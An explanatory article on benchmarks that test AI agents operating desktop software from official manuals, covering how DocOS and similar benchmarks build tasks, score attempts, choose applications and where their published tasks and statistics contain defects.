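# Testing AI agents on software tasks taken from official manuals: building the tasks, judging completion, and measuring difficulty by steps and prompt length

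## How an agent is tested on a task from a software manual

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), using the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring each attempt. Several benchmarks use manual-based tasks, which are written from the official documentation of real applications. For example, the JetBrains manual for PyCharm, a programming tool, has a page on moving a block of code into its own method. Researchers can write down the goal from that page, open PyCharm on a test computer and check whether an agent achieves it.

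*DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 817 manual-based tasks in 20 applications. PyCharm has the most tasks, and the other applications include Blender (3D graphics), Zotero (bibliographies), Zulip (team chat) and Grafana (dashboards). Each attempt has two phases. In the search phase, the agent has 15 steps to find the documentation page for its task in a web browser, Microsoft Edge. Liu and colleagues score this phase by comparing the web address the agent reached with the address of the right page. In the execution phase, the agent has 50 steps to carry out the procedure in the application, and they score whether it completed the task. They criticize most earlier tests because agents in them rely on knowledge from training, which tends to be inadequate for tasks involving obscure features.

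### One attempt in PyCharm

For the task on moving code into a method, the agent gets a one-sentence instruction to extract a selected block of code into a new method, name the method and configure its parameters, so that a call to the method replaces the old code. Liu and colleagues also keep the address of the documentation page linked to the task and a list of five steps taken from that page, but the agent does not get either with the instruction.

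A method (or function) is a piece of code that other code can run by name. The instruction leaves open which block to extract and what to call the result, so suppose the file on the screen is the example in JetBrains' *Extract Method*. Its function `calculate_tax` takes a category and an income. Six lines set a discount of 10 for category A, 5 for category B, and 0 for anything else. A last line applies the discount to the income. After a correct extraction, those six lines are in a new function, `calc_discount`. A single line in `calculate_tax` replaces them and calls the new function, and the program computes the same results as before.

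Once the agent has found the page, it receives a screenshot of PyCharm and must answer with an action. DocOS allows 16 actions, including moving the pointer, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing text and pressing a key combination. Positions are given as coordinates on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. The agent moves the pointer to the start of the six lines and gets a new screenshot. It drags to the end of the block, and the next screenshot shows the lines highlighted. It presses Ctrl+Alt+M and sees the Extract Method dialog. It types `calc_discount` into the name field, checks whether the parameter `category` is ticked, and clicks OK. The last screenshot shows the call to `calc_discount` in place of the six lines, and the agent issues the action DONE.

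Each click, key press, scroll, drag or typed string in that story is an atomic action. Each round of observing the screen, deciding and acting is an agent step, and the full record of the attempt is its trajectory. The step budget (50 here) is the maximum number of agent steps before the researchers stop the attempt. Agent steps are a different unit from documented steps, which are the items in the manual's procedure, even when the two counts are close. The extraction takes about six agent steps if nothing goes wrong, while the manual lists five documented steps, one of which includes checking a preview, which needs no click.

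Researchers usually write this loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything from the open windows to the files on disk. The agent gets only an observation $o_t$, in this case the screenshot. It then picks an action $a_t$ according to its policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_{t-1}, I, D)$$

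Here $h_{t-1}$ is the history of the attempt so far, $I$ is the instruction and $D$ is the document the agent found in its search. During the search phase, the expression omits $D$. The action changes the computer's state to $s_{t+1}$, which produces a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. The state is only partially observable because, for example, a screenshot can show the new function in the editor without showing whether PyCharm has saved it to disk.

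The loop and the action set follow a design for general desktop tasks from *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *OSWorld* runs each attempt in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved as a snapshot and restored, so one agent's changes do not carry over to the next agent's attempt. The loop ends when the agent issues DONE, when it issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or when the budget runs out. In *OSWorld*, FAIL earns the point if the task is impossible.

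An agent ends its attempt by issuing DONE, but it can do this after extracting the wrong lines or while the dialog is still open. Either a final-state check or a model judge must therefore determine whether the agent completed the task. A final-state check is a program that inspects files, settings or application data after the attempt. DocOS instead uses a model judge, an AI model that reads the record of the attempt.

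JetBrains renamed the command in the manual for PyCharm 2026.2. JetBrains' *Extract Function* (2026) gives essentially the same procedure as the DocOS steps, but the menu entry is now "Function" instead of "Method". An agent that reads the current page but works in an older copy of PyCharm must work out that both names refer to the same command.

### From verdicts to a success rate

The headline number of a benchmark is normally the success rate, the share of tasks judged complete. A success rate from a limited number of tasks carries some luck, since a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different number. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks with a pass-or-fail result, where $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of tasks:

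$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A single pass-or-fail result has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is in the same units as the score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score.

The best agent that Liu and colleagues tested, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 17.31% of the tasks. With $n = 817$, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. They tested fairly small models, far weaker than the strongest agents of late 2026, so the result doesn't show what current agents can do.

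But the 17.31% score is probably not based on 817 attempts, because no whole number of successes out of 817 gives that rate: 141 gives 17.26% and 142 gives 17.38%. DocOS sorts its tasks into easy, medium and hard by their number of steps, and the three published rates for UI-TARS-1.5-7B fit 25 successes in 81 easy tasks, 31 in 179 medium ones and 34 in 260 hard ones. These add up to 90 in 520, or 17.31%. The same three denominators reproduce every completion rate in the main results for MAI-UI-8B, GUI-Owl-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to the second decimal, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The remaining two agents need other denominators. The score therefore most likely rests on 520 attempts, although this leaves unexplained how 260 of them could be hard tasks when the collection lists only 254. Liu and colleagues define the rate over "the total number of evaluation tasks" but don't give that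 total separately.

With $n = 520$ the standard error rises to 1.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 21%.

Even this range is likely too narrow, because the formula assumes independent tasks. Of the 817 tasks in DocOS, 420 come from PyCharm and IntelliJ IDEA, two JetBrains programs with much the same menus and dialogs. An agent that cannot handle one JetBrains dialog will probably fail many of these tasks. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the corrected standard error was about three times as large as the uncorrected one.

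The right interval also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The simple standard error suits the wider population. It is too large for the fixed set, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty there and only the agent's inconsistency between runs remains. Testing whether an agent can follow software manuals in general requires the interval for the wider population, and assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of it.

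### The manual as source and as help

Success on a manual-based task is not by itself evidence that an agent can use a manual. Test designers use the manual to write the task, and they decide separately whether to have the agent read it during the attempt. An agent may complete the code extraction in PyCharm without opening the documentation, because it knows the Refactor menu from training or finds the command by looking through the menus.

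The DocOS results suggest that something like this happens often. Qwen3-VL-8B reached the right documentation page in 42% of its searches and completed 4% of the tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B reached the right page in 2.5% of its searches and completed 17%. The second agent's success mostly did not come from the reference page, though it may have found something useful on other pages.

In *Spider2-V*, Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024) used manuals both to write tasks and to help the agent complete them. They wrote 494 tasks in 20 professional data tools, such as BigQuery and Airbyte, from official tutorials. They separately crawled the tools' websites and collected 11,231 documents. A retrieval program uses the task instruction to search these documents and adds the four best-matching passages to the agent's prompt. The main difference from DocOS is that the agent does no searching itself, whereas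 in DocOS finding the page is part of the test.

### Why authors start from manuals

Some benchmark designers invent tasks or collect users' questions. Xie and colleagues drew on forums as well as tutorials and guidelines. Procedures in official documentation are more trustworthy than those in a stranger's forum post because the software's makers publish them. Official documentation also covers functions that few people use. Liu and colleagues wanted these "long-tailed" tasks, which are so rare that a model is unlikely to have learned the procedure in training.

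Manual pages are useful for testing probably mainly because they describe a known way to complete the task. If an agent fails at an invented task, the task itself may have been impossible. A person can check a documented procedure first by following its steps. Cao and colleagues, who call official tutorials "an excellent starting point", had annotators work through each tutorial in the virtual machine before writing any task from it.

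The known way may not be the only one, though. JetBrains lists three ways to open the dialog in the PyCharm example (main menu, context menu and keyboard shortcut), and a programmer could also produce the same code by retyping it. Since the earliest work of this kind, researchers have had difficulty deciding how to treat an agent that takes another route.

### From Windows help pages to DocOS

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues took 128 articles from Microsoft's help website and trained a program to follow their instructions in Windows 2000, inside a virtual machine. An article needed 10.37 actions on average. They tested the program by comparing its actions with sequences they had written by hand, because they found that checking whether the computer problem was fixed at the end was "a challenging system issue in its own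 right". For training they used a rougher signal. If no word in the next sentence of the article matched anything on the screen, the program had presumably gone wrong earlier. With that signal alone, it got every action right in 15 of the 40 test articles, compared with 21 for a version trained on hand-written sequences.

*Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences* (Li, He and colleagues, 2020) tests a model on PixelHelp, a set of 187 instructions from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones. The instructions have two to eight steps, with a median of four. The set excludes instructions that depend on a user's choice, such as which app to uninstall, and those that involve a physical button, which the simulated phone lacked. People carried out each instruction while a logger recorded their actions. The model reproduced the complete recorded sequence for 132 of the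 187 instructions (70.59%).

Both of these projects gave the program the manual's full procedure as its instruction. The program had to turn the sentences into clicks, and a different but equally good sequence of clicks counted as an error. Xie and colleagues criticize scoring against recorded demonstrations in general for penalizing valid alternatives in this way.

In Spider2-V, Cao and colleagues check the state of the computer at the end, so any route to the goal counts. They also wrote each task in two versions, one that gives only the goal and one that spells out the steps. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, completed 11.3% of the goal-only versions and 16.2% of the step-by-step ones. Having the steps helped, but most of the failures remained, so a good part of the difficulty in 2024 lay in operating the software.

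In DocOS, the instruction states only the goal, and the agent has to find the procedure on the open web. This is closer to what a person does with unfamiliar software, but it also gives the agent more ways to fail. Among the failed attempts they examined, Liu and colleagues found agents that stopped at a neighboring page of the manual, relied on a third-party tutorial, skipped the search altogether, or found the right page and then clicked the wrong thing.

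## Choosing the applications and the manual pages

Before writing tasks, benchmark designers choose the applications, their versions, the manual pages, and the number of tasks per application. These choices largely determine what the success rate measures.

### Which applications

For DocOS, Liu and colleagues collected documentation from the official websites of 20 applications, ranging from programming tools to a media player. They wanted variety but give no rule for choosing the programs. Cao and colleagues instead wanted Spider2-V to cover every stage of one profession, data engineering, from storing data to scheduling the programs that process it. Ten annotators collected 217 URLs of official tutorials for the tools involved. A Spider2-V score therefore gives a fairly clear measure of how well an agent does a data engineer's work, while the mix of applications in DocOS matches no particular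 user.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) covers more professions, with 436 tasks in 13 common applications from six disciplines. The applications include AutoCAD for architecture, ChemDraw for chemistry and NVivo for sociology. Domain experts took the 252 simplest tasks from official manuals. Most of the applications are commercial Windows programs, because much professional software runs only on Windows or runs best there. The tasks are close to real work, but other researchers need software licenses to repeat the test.

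Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, instead used ten open-source applications, whose code anyone can read and change, so they could monitor events inside a program while the agent worked. Between attempts, they restored only the application's saved user data, which is faster than restoring a whole virtual machine. They also looked for applications with a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an AI model call a program's functions directly instead of clicking. Five of the ten (Anki, Blender, Visual Studio Code, Zotero and Zulip) are also in DocOS. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that requiring open source limits the benchmark's breadth. The requirement rules out Excel, Photoshop and AutoCAD, which many people use at work.

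The most systematic rule comes from Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, who select software by its economic weight. They start with about 900 US occupations and estimate each one's share of gross domestic product (GDP) from employment and wages. A language model with web search then lists the software that each occupation uses, about 16,600 programs in all. The weight of a program is a sum over occupations:

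$$\mathrm{GDP}_{\text{software}} = \sum_{\text{occ}} \mathrm{GDP}_{\text{occ}} \times p_{\text{computer}} \times s_{\text{category}} \times s_{\text{software}}$$

Here $p_{\text{computer}}$ is the fraction of the occupation's work that involves computers, $s_{\text{category}}$ is the share of that computer work done in one category of software, and $s_{\text{software}}$ is the program's share within that category. In an invented example, an occupation produces $10 billion, does half of its work on computers, and does 40% of that computer work in spreadsheets. If Excel has 80% of spreadsheet use, the occupation adds $1.6 billion to Excel's weight.

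The language model also estimates the last two factors, so the result is only a rough ranking. A bigger problem is that most of the important programs can't be used for testing. Only about 3,400 of the 16,600 are free, have a graphical interface, and run without an online account or special hardware. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced the others with the closest free alternative, such as LibreOffice Calc for Excel. The substitute keeps the original's economic weight, but an agent that can use Calc may still have trouble with Excel's menus. They chose 100 of about 500 programs purely by economic weight and the rest to cover particular fields and occupations, then built environments for 200 programs. AI models wrote the tasks for these programs, but designers of manual-based tasks could use the same selection rule.

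### Accounts and versions

In Spider2-V, 170 of the 494 tasks need an account on a company's server because they use BigQuery, Snowflake, dbt Cloud or ServiceNow. Leaving these services out would make the benchmark much less realistic, since data engineers use them all the time. But restoring a snapshot of the test computer doesn't undo what an agent did on a company's server, so Cao and colleagues wrote scripts that reset the cloud workspace and log in before each attempt.

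Their GPT-4o agent completed 10.6% of the tasks with accounts and 15.6% of the others. They suspect that network delays, pop-up windows and fuller menus lowered the first rate. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance, and the two groups also involve different programs.

If some tasks require an online account, the number of tasks researchers run can vary. Eight of the 369 tasks in OSWorld use Google Drive, and Xie and colleagues let researchers either set these up by hand or leave them out and report results on the other 361.

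DocOS has tasks of this kind too. In one Odoo task, the agent must create and publish an app on Facebook's developer site so that people can log in to Odoo with Facebook. In an Element task, the agent must register a new account on the Matrix chat network. If it succeeds, the account remains on an outside server after the researchers reset the test computer, so the next agent can't register the same name.

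Designers can freeze the version of a program that they install themselves. *ProSoftArena* lists exact versions, such as Photoshop 26.7 and Visual Studio Code 1.99.3. Cao and colleagues also downloaded documentation that matched their installed software, including the manual for version 1.7.2 of Dagster, a scheduling tool. Designers cannot freeze a cloud service, because its provider can change the interface at any time.

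DocOS uses documentation on the live web. Its links for Blender and Element contain the word "latest", its Godot example links to a "stable" edition, and only its Odoo link names a version, 19.0. Live documentation lets agents search the same pages a person would search today, but a fixed copy would give every agent the same text and let researchers repeat the test later. DocOS does save the pages that agents open, so researchers can at least check afterwards what an agent read.

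Live addresses also make searches harder to score. In one published DocOS example, an agent needed to find out how to snap images into place in Blender's video editor. It reached the "dev" edition of the manual's page on snapping in that editor. Liu and colleagues present this as a failed search, but the expected address printed beside it leads to a page about a sun-beams filter. In another example, the expected address for an IntelliJ IDEA task leads to the manual of Godot, a game engine. These errors may appear only in the printed examples, but if they are also in the dataset, the search scores are too low. The Blender search would have failed even if the right page had been recorded, because the scoring program looks for the expected address inside the one the agent reached, and "dev" doesn't match "latest".

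### Which pages

Much of a manual is unsuitable for tasks, including release notes, lists of options and explanations of concepts. For DocOS, Liu and colleagues had a language model select the pages that describe a goal and give clear step-by-step instructions for a graphical interface. This ensures that every task has a documented procedure, but it favors applications whose manuals consist of numbered procedures. It also removes pages that explain what each setting does, and people often need those pages for harder problems.

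Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals*, exclude more. Their system, MAGE, turns manuals into practice tasks for training an agent. They divide each manual into sections and drop those that cover:

- introductory material and application overviews
- version updates
- file sharing
- operations that need outside resources or other applications

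For the workplace chat program Slack, they also drop sections about features that a free workspace lacks. A language model writes up to two tasks from each remaining section, and they keep a sample. The 2,045 sections from Slack's help pages yielded 60 tasks, while the 536 from the LibreOffice Calc guide yielded 228, so a manual's length is a poor predictor of how many tasks it will supply.

These exclusions would have removed some awkward DocOS tasks, including the one that connects Odoo to Facebook. They would probably also have removed a task from Grafana's manual on recording network traffic for a support request, which barely tests Grafana because the agent does almost all of it in the Edge browser's developer tools. But sharing files and connecting programs are a large part of office work, and a benchmark without them can't show whether an agent can do either.

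Automatically collected pages need checking too. Cao and colleagues discarded nearly half of the 21,239 pages they downloaded for their agent to search. Dagster's website accounted for 97% of the discarded pages, mostly because its links to documentation for unreleased versions didn't open.

### How many tasks from each application

The number of tasks per application in DocOS is very uneven:

| Application | Kind of software | Tasks | Share |
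|---|---|---:|---:|
| PyCharm | programming | 257 | 31.5% |
| IntelliJ IDEA | programming | 163 | 20.0% |
| Blender | 3D graphics | 125 | 15.3% |
| Postman | testing web services | 94 | 11.5% |
| Godot | game development | 41 | 5.0% |
| Zotero | bibliographies | 39 | 4.8% |
| Zulip | team chat | 20 | 2.4% |
| Element | chat | 13 | 1.6% |
| NetBeans | programming | 13 | 1.6% |
| Visual Studio Code | programming | 12 | 1.5% |
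| Anki | flashcards | 8 | 1.0% |
| Odoo | business management | 7 | 0.9% |
| Grafana | dashboards | 6 | 0.7% |
| Emby | media server | 4 | 0.5% |
| Metabase | data analysis | 4 | 0.5% |
| Cryptomator | file encryption | 3 | 0.4% |
| Notepad++ | text editing | 3 | 0.4% |
| Signal | messaging | 3 | 0.4% |
| Geany | programming | 1 | 0.1% |
| VLC | media player | 1 | 0.1% |

The two JetBrains programs supply 51.4% of the tasks. The four applications with the most tasks supply 78.2%, while the ten with the fewest supply 40 tasks in total. Liu and colleagues don't explain the imbalance. One likely reason is that JetBrains writes much of its help as numbered procedures, which the study's page filter accepts.

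The effective number of applications, $1/\sum_a s_a^2$, is a useful summary of such a distribution. Here $s_a$ is the share of tasks from application $a$. The effective number equals the actual number of applications when all have equal shares, and it falls as the tasks become concentrated in a few applications. DocOS has 20 applications, but its effective number is 5.5. MCPWorld is more varied by this measure, with an effective number of 9.3, because its tasks are spread more evenly over its 10 applications, with 8 to 25 tasks each.

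The small groups in DocOS have too few tasks to support conclusions about a type of software. Grafana and Metabase, the two analytics programs, have ten tasks together. If an agent completed five of them, the standard error of its 50% success rate would be about 16 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 19% to 81%. For PyCharm alone, with 257 tasks, the standard error at the same success rate would be about 3 points. DocOS therefore measures agents' performance much more precisely in JetBrains programs than in analytics software.

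### Averaging over tasks or over applications

With uneven numbers of tasks, the overall score depends on how researchers average. The usual method is to average over tasks, so each application counts in proportion to its number of tasks. The alternative is to compute a success rate for each application and average those rates. If application $a$ has $n_a$ of the $N$ tasks and success rate $p_a$, and there are $A$ applications, the two averages are:

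$$P_{\text{tasks}} = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,p_a \qquad\qquad P_{\text{apps}} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_a p_a$$

The following invented example has 100 tasks in three applications:

| | Code editor (80 tasks) | Chat program (10 tasks) | Drawing program (10 tasks) | Average over tasks | Average over applications |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent A | 50% | 10% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| Agent B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

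Agent A is slightly ahead on the average over tasks and far behind on the average over applications. The average over tasks estimates how often an agent succeeds on tasks mixed as they are in the benchmark, so it suits someone whose own work has a similar mix, such as a programmer who occasionally uses a chat program. The average over applications estimates how often the agent succeeds on a random task from a randomly chosen application, which is closer to measuring whether it can handle software in general.

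The choice also affects published comparisons. Yoon and colleagues average over all tasks in five OSWorld applications, which leaves an agent called EvoCUA without manuals (47.5%) and UI-TARS-1.5 with their manual-based system (47.3%) practically tied. If each application counts equally, their published rates average 52.2% for EvoCUA and 50.1% for UI-TARS-1.5. The gap widens because UI-TARS-1.5 with the manuals does relatively well in spreadsheets and slides, which make up more than half of the tasks but only two of the five applications.

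Averaging over applications gives a less precise result when some of them have very few tasks. Suppose an agent had a 50% chance of success on every DocOS task. The standard error would be 1.7 points for the average over all 817 tasks, but 5.2 points for the average over the 20 applications. Nearly half of the variance in the second average would come from Geany and VLC, which have one task each. So researchers can't fully correct for uneven task counts by changing how they average the results. Setting a minimum number of tasks per application would help more, and so would publishing the success rate for each application, which Liu and colleagues don't do.

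Neither average reflects how much people use each program. To account for this, researchers could weight the success rates by hours of use or by economic estimates like those in *Gym-Anything*.

### Whether the pages are new to the model

The rare functions in DocOS may be more familiar to models than Liu and colleagues intended. Even a function that few people use can have a public manual page, which web crawlers can collect like any other page. Most large models were probably trained on the manuals for PyCharm, Blender and Visual Studio Code, although companies don't usually publish full lists of their training data.

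DocOS's only check on whether the models had already seen the manuals is a run without documents, in which all six agents kept more than 90% of the success rate they had with documents. This doesn't prove that the models had seen the manuals, since the agents may have found the commands in the menus. Failing a task wouldn't prove that a model hadn't seen the manual either, because it may know the right menu and click in the wrong place.

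Yoon and colleagues had a related concern that developers may have trained agents on the OSWorld tasks themselves, so they wrote 30 new test tasks for Slack, which several widely used benchmarks don't include. This probably reduces the problem, but Slack's help pages are public too, so the models may well have read them.

Cao and colleagues required at least two changes to each tutorial. In one task, they replaced the tutorial's sample project with a different one and added a daily run at 10:00. A model that has memorized the tutorial can't succeed just by repeating its commands. However, it may still have memorized which menus and settings to use, and a manual is supposed to provide that knowledge.

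Researchers could check more directly by asking a model to describe the procedure without showing it the application, then comparing the answer with the manual. This would separate knowing the steps from being able to carry them out. If a model's training data is public, they could also search it for sentences from the manual page. Another option is to choose functions that a company added after the model's training ended, though this check stops working once newer models arrive.

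Open-source applications allow a stricter test of whether an agent uses the manual. Researchers could rename or move commands in their own copy of the program and edit the manual to match. No model could have seen that version in training, so an agent that found the changed commands right away would very likely have got them from the manual. Yan and colleagues used their access to the programs' code for scoring, and could use it for this test too.

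## Turning a manual page into a task

A manual page explains a function for all users, while a test task has to cover one specific case. JetBrains can tell readers to select a block of code, but a task designer has to decide which block, in which file, and what the file should contain afterwards. A good task therefore needs a starting state, an instruction with only one reasonable meaning, and an end state that researchers can check, and manual pages rarely supply any of these.

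### Three procedures

For DocOS, Liu and colleagues wrote each task's instruction and prerequisites by hand. A crawler downloaded the documentation, and a script removed navigation bars, advertisements and boilerplate while keeping descriptions of functions and step-by-step instructions. Liu and colleagues then filtered thousands of candidates down to the 817 tasks, keeping those that matched the documentation, that had a clear, unambiguous instruction, and that a person could realistically carry out in the application. Annotators also tried tasks in the real software, using the instruction and the linked page, and reported anything that was ambiguous or didn't work.

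The source of the documented steps is less clear. The crawler extracted instructions and headings from the pages, and some of the printed steps follow their page almost paragraph by paragraph. The printed examples also leave out the prerequisites, so readers can't tell which files or data the agent starts with.

Cao and colleagues put more work into each Spider2-V task. They illustrate their six stages with a tutorial on running dbt, a tool for transforming data, from Airflow, a program that schedules data jobs:

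1. Annotators collect tutorials from the official websites.
2. An annotator works through one tutorial and notes its main points. The Airflow tutorial has five.
3. The annotator picks a few of these points, two for the Airflow task, and writes the short and the detailed instruction, including the required changes to the tutorial.
4. The annotator writes functions that prepare the computer. For the Airflow task, these copy an unfinished project into the virtual machine, start Airflow's web server, open the necessary applications and log in.
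5. The annotator writes a function that checks the result. For the Airflow task, it runs the finished job, confirms that the job succeeds, and compares the job's parts and schedule with the correct ones.
6. Two other annotators test the task.

In the sixth stage, the two testers check that the task reflects real use, that the detailed instruction achieves what the short one asks for, and that the computer returns to the same state each time. They also follow the detailed instruction, sometimes varying steps that don't matter, to confirm that the checker accepts a correct result. They then make deliberate mistakes to confirm that the checker scores them zero. This last test is especially valuable because a checker that accepts everything would pass every test that uses a correct attempt. Cao and colleagues discard any task that fails one of these tests.

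Building a task took about four hours on average, including the cross-checking. At that rate, the 494 tasks took nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Yoon and colleagues leave the writing to a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which receives the text and images of each manual section. The prompt contains detailed rules, of which these matter most:

- The program starts with a blank or default screen, without any existing files, tables or conversations.
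- If the main task needs data, a separate setup task creates it. The main task may only apply the function from the manual.
- The result must be visible on the screen. This rules out tasks such as opening a menu, checking that a feature exists or saving a file.
- The agent must not have to make a free choice, such as picking any color it likes.
- Every step is a single action in the interface, and the model must not invent features that the section doesn't mention.

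For a manual section on hiding spreadsheet columns, the setup task might be to type given numbers into columns A to C, and the main task might be to hide column B.

With this division, nobody has to prepare files, but the agent has to prepare its own starting state. Of the 855 tasks that Yoon and colleagues generated for six applications, 546 have a setup task. An agent starts the main task only if it completes the setup. If the agents attempted every task five times, as Yoon and colleagues describe, the published counts imply that the agents completed the setup in only 37% of attempts overall and 9% in the image editor GIMP.

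These tasks are for training, where this matters less than in a test. Yoon and colleagues wrote their 30 Slack test tasks independently of the manual, but kept the same division and gave 12 of them a setup task. With MAGE, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 57% of the 18 tasks without setup, and the published averages imply 38% for the other 12. The two groups contain different tasks, so the setup may not explain the whole gap. But an agent that can't create a channel can't be tested on renaming one. Scripts like those in Spider2-V avoid this problem by giving every agent the same starting state.

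### How many tasks are sound

Liu and colleagues had people check 160 of the finished DocOS tasks, about a fifth of the collection, for consistency with the manual, clarity and feasibility, and 148 (92.5%) passed. If the sample is representative, about 60 of the 817 tasks are defective, with a 95% interval from roughly 30 to 95. Defective tasks could then account for only a small share of the failures of an agent that completes 17% of the tasks, but most of the failures of one that completes 90%.

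Yoon and colleagues inspected 150 of MAGE's generated tasks, 50 each from the LibreOffice programs Calc (spreadsheets), Impress (slides) and Writer (documents):

| Program | Useful to a real user | Feasible | Result visible in screenshots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calc | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Impress | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Writer | 96% | 88% | 100% |
| All three | 93.3% | 84.0% | 100% |

Yoon and colleagues don't say how many tasks were both useful and feasible. The share is between 77% and 84%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Most of the infeasible tasks had an ambiguous instruction or lacked a file or object that the agent needed. The prompt has rules against missing objects and free choices, but the model evidently doesn't always follow them.

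The higher pass rate for DocOS isn't good evidence that people write better tasks than models do, because Liu and colleagues checked tasks that had already survived a filter, while Yoon and colleagues checked theirs before filtering. The two teams also used different criteria.

Defective tasks are also less harmful in training than in a benchmark. MAGE ignores any task on which all attempts received the same reward, so an impossible task normally wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything wrong. In a benchmark, an impossible task counts as a failure for every agent.

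### Defects in the DocOS examples

Liu and colleagues print one complete task for each of 14 applications and several that agents failed. Some of these tasks have defects that the filter should probably have caught.

In the Anki task, the agent has to fix display problems on Linux by enabling software rendering, which means drawing the screen without the graphics card. Anki's manual gives two ways to do this, through the preferences or with a terminal command, followed by instructions for switching back. DocOS turns these into three consecutive steps. The second is an alternative to the first, and the third undoes both, so an agent that carried out all three would end up with the original setting.

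A step may also be missing. According to Anki's *Display Issues on macOS*, users have to restart the program after changing the driver in the preferences. Neither the Linux page nor the DocOS task mentions a restart. If Linux needs one too, an agent could follow the steps correctly and still not fix the display.

The Notepad++ task has no identifiable goal. The agent must use the Run dialog "to execute commands, save and manage Run entries, and run commands with examples", but the instruction doesn't name a command. The manual page, *Running External Commands*, describes a menu and its buttons, and the documented steps mostly follow the page's order. One step is to click Cancel, another is to look at examples, and the last is a warning to run only commands from trusted sources, which doesn't correspond to any action in the program. Steps like this also inflate the step count.

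In the Zulip task, the agent must "enable or disable" Do Not Disturb. Since either setting satisfies the instruction, an agent that changes nothing has arguably succeeded.

Nine of the Odoo task's 11 steps take place on Meta's website for developers, where the agent needs an account that the instruction doesn't provide. Odoo's *Facebook sign-in authentication* warns that, depending on the account, Meta may require further verification before it publishes the app, so an agent could do everything right and still fail.

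The part of the task inside Odoo has errors too. According to Odoo's page, users tick a box labeled "OAuth Authentication", save and log in again before opening the list of login providers. The DocOS steps omit these three actions and give a different menu path to the list.

A Blender task asks the agent to explain how to use the Hook modifier, which deforms one object when another moves, and to include an example with an Empty, a Blender object without any geometry. But none of the 16 DocOS actions lets the agent send an answer to the user, and a correct explanation wouldn't change anything in Blender. Blender's *Hook Modifier* page is mostly a list of options. It mentions that users often choose an Empty but gives no worked example. Liu and colleagues present this attempt as a failure because the agent used a third-party tutorial, although looking for one was quite sensible given what the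 task asks for.

On a strict reading, at least three of the 14 complete examples (the Notepad++, Odoo and Zulip tasks) fail the published criteria, compared with about one in 13 in the audit. This doesn't refute the audit, because the 14 examples are a small, non-random sample. The three applications supply only 30 of the 817 tasks, and the many PyCharm tasks may well be better.

The people who checked the tasks may also have been lenient without noticing. A person who reads a vague instruction tends to pick a sensible case, carry it out and report that the task works. Designers could catch this by giving the instruction to two people separately. If both follow it reasonably but get different results, the instruction is ambiguous.

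### A sound task from the Zotero page

The DocOS task for Zotero is easier to repair. The agent must find and merge duplicate items in a reference library, "choosing a master item", but the instruction doesn't specify which duplicates to merge or which version to keep. The task's eight documented steps include background on how Zotero finds duplicates, an optional sorting step, a way to deselect an item and a second way to merge.

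Zotero's *Duplicate Detection* contains enough information for a much more precise task. The library in this version is invented:

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Zotero is open with syncing turned off and an empty trash. The library has 40 entries, and two of them are for the article "Sleep and Memory in Later Life", with the same DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). The first is in the collection "Thesis", has the tag "to read" and gives the journal as "J. Sleep Stud." The second is in the collection "Teaching", has the tag "methods" and gives the journal as "Journal of Sleep Studies". The library also contains two reports by M. Lee, both with the title "Annual Report", from 2022 and 2023. |
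| Instruction | My library has two entries for the article "Sleep and Memory in Later Life". Merge them into one and keep the full journal name. Don't change anything else. |
| Required end state | One entry for the article remains outside the trash. It has the full journal name, both collections and both tags. The other entry is in the trash, and Zotero's data records that the remaining entry replaces it. |
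| Forbidden side effects | Any change to the other 38 entries, any new entry, collection or tag, and emptying the trash. |

The two annual reports test whether the agent checks items before merging them. Zotero looks for matching titles, DOIs and ISBNs (the identifiers of books). If these match or are absent, it also compares the authors and checks whether the years are at most one apart. By this rule, the two reports should appear in the list of duplicates although they are different documents. In the Zotero forum thread *Merge*, a user warned in 2018 that the detection can label similar items as duplicates, and advised people to check each item before merging. An agent that merges everything on the list would damage the library and should fail the task. A designer would still have to confirm that the installed version of Zotero lists the two reports as duplicates.

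The task must also distinguish merging from deleting. After an agent deletes the first entry, the library looks tidy, but that entry's collection and tag are lost. According to Zotero, merging keeps both. Zotero's word processor plugins also recognize merged items, so citations in existing documents continue to work. An agent could copy the collection and tag before deleting the entry, but this wouldn't preserve the citations.

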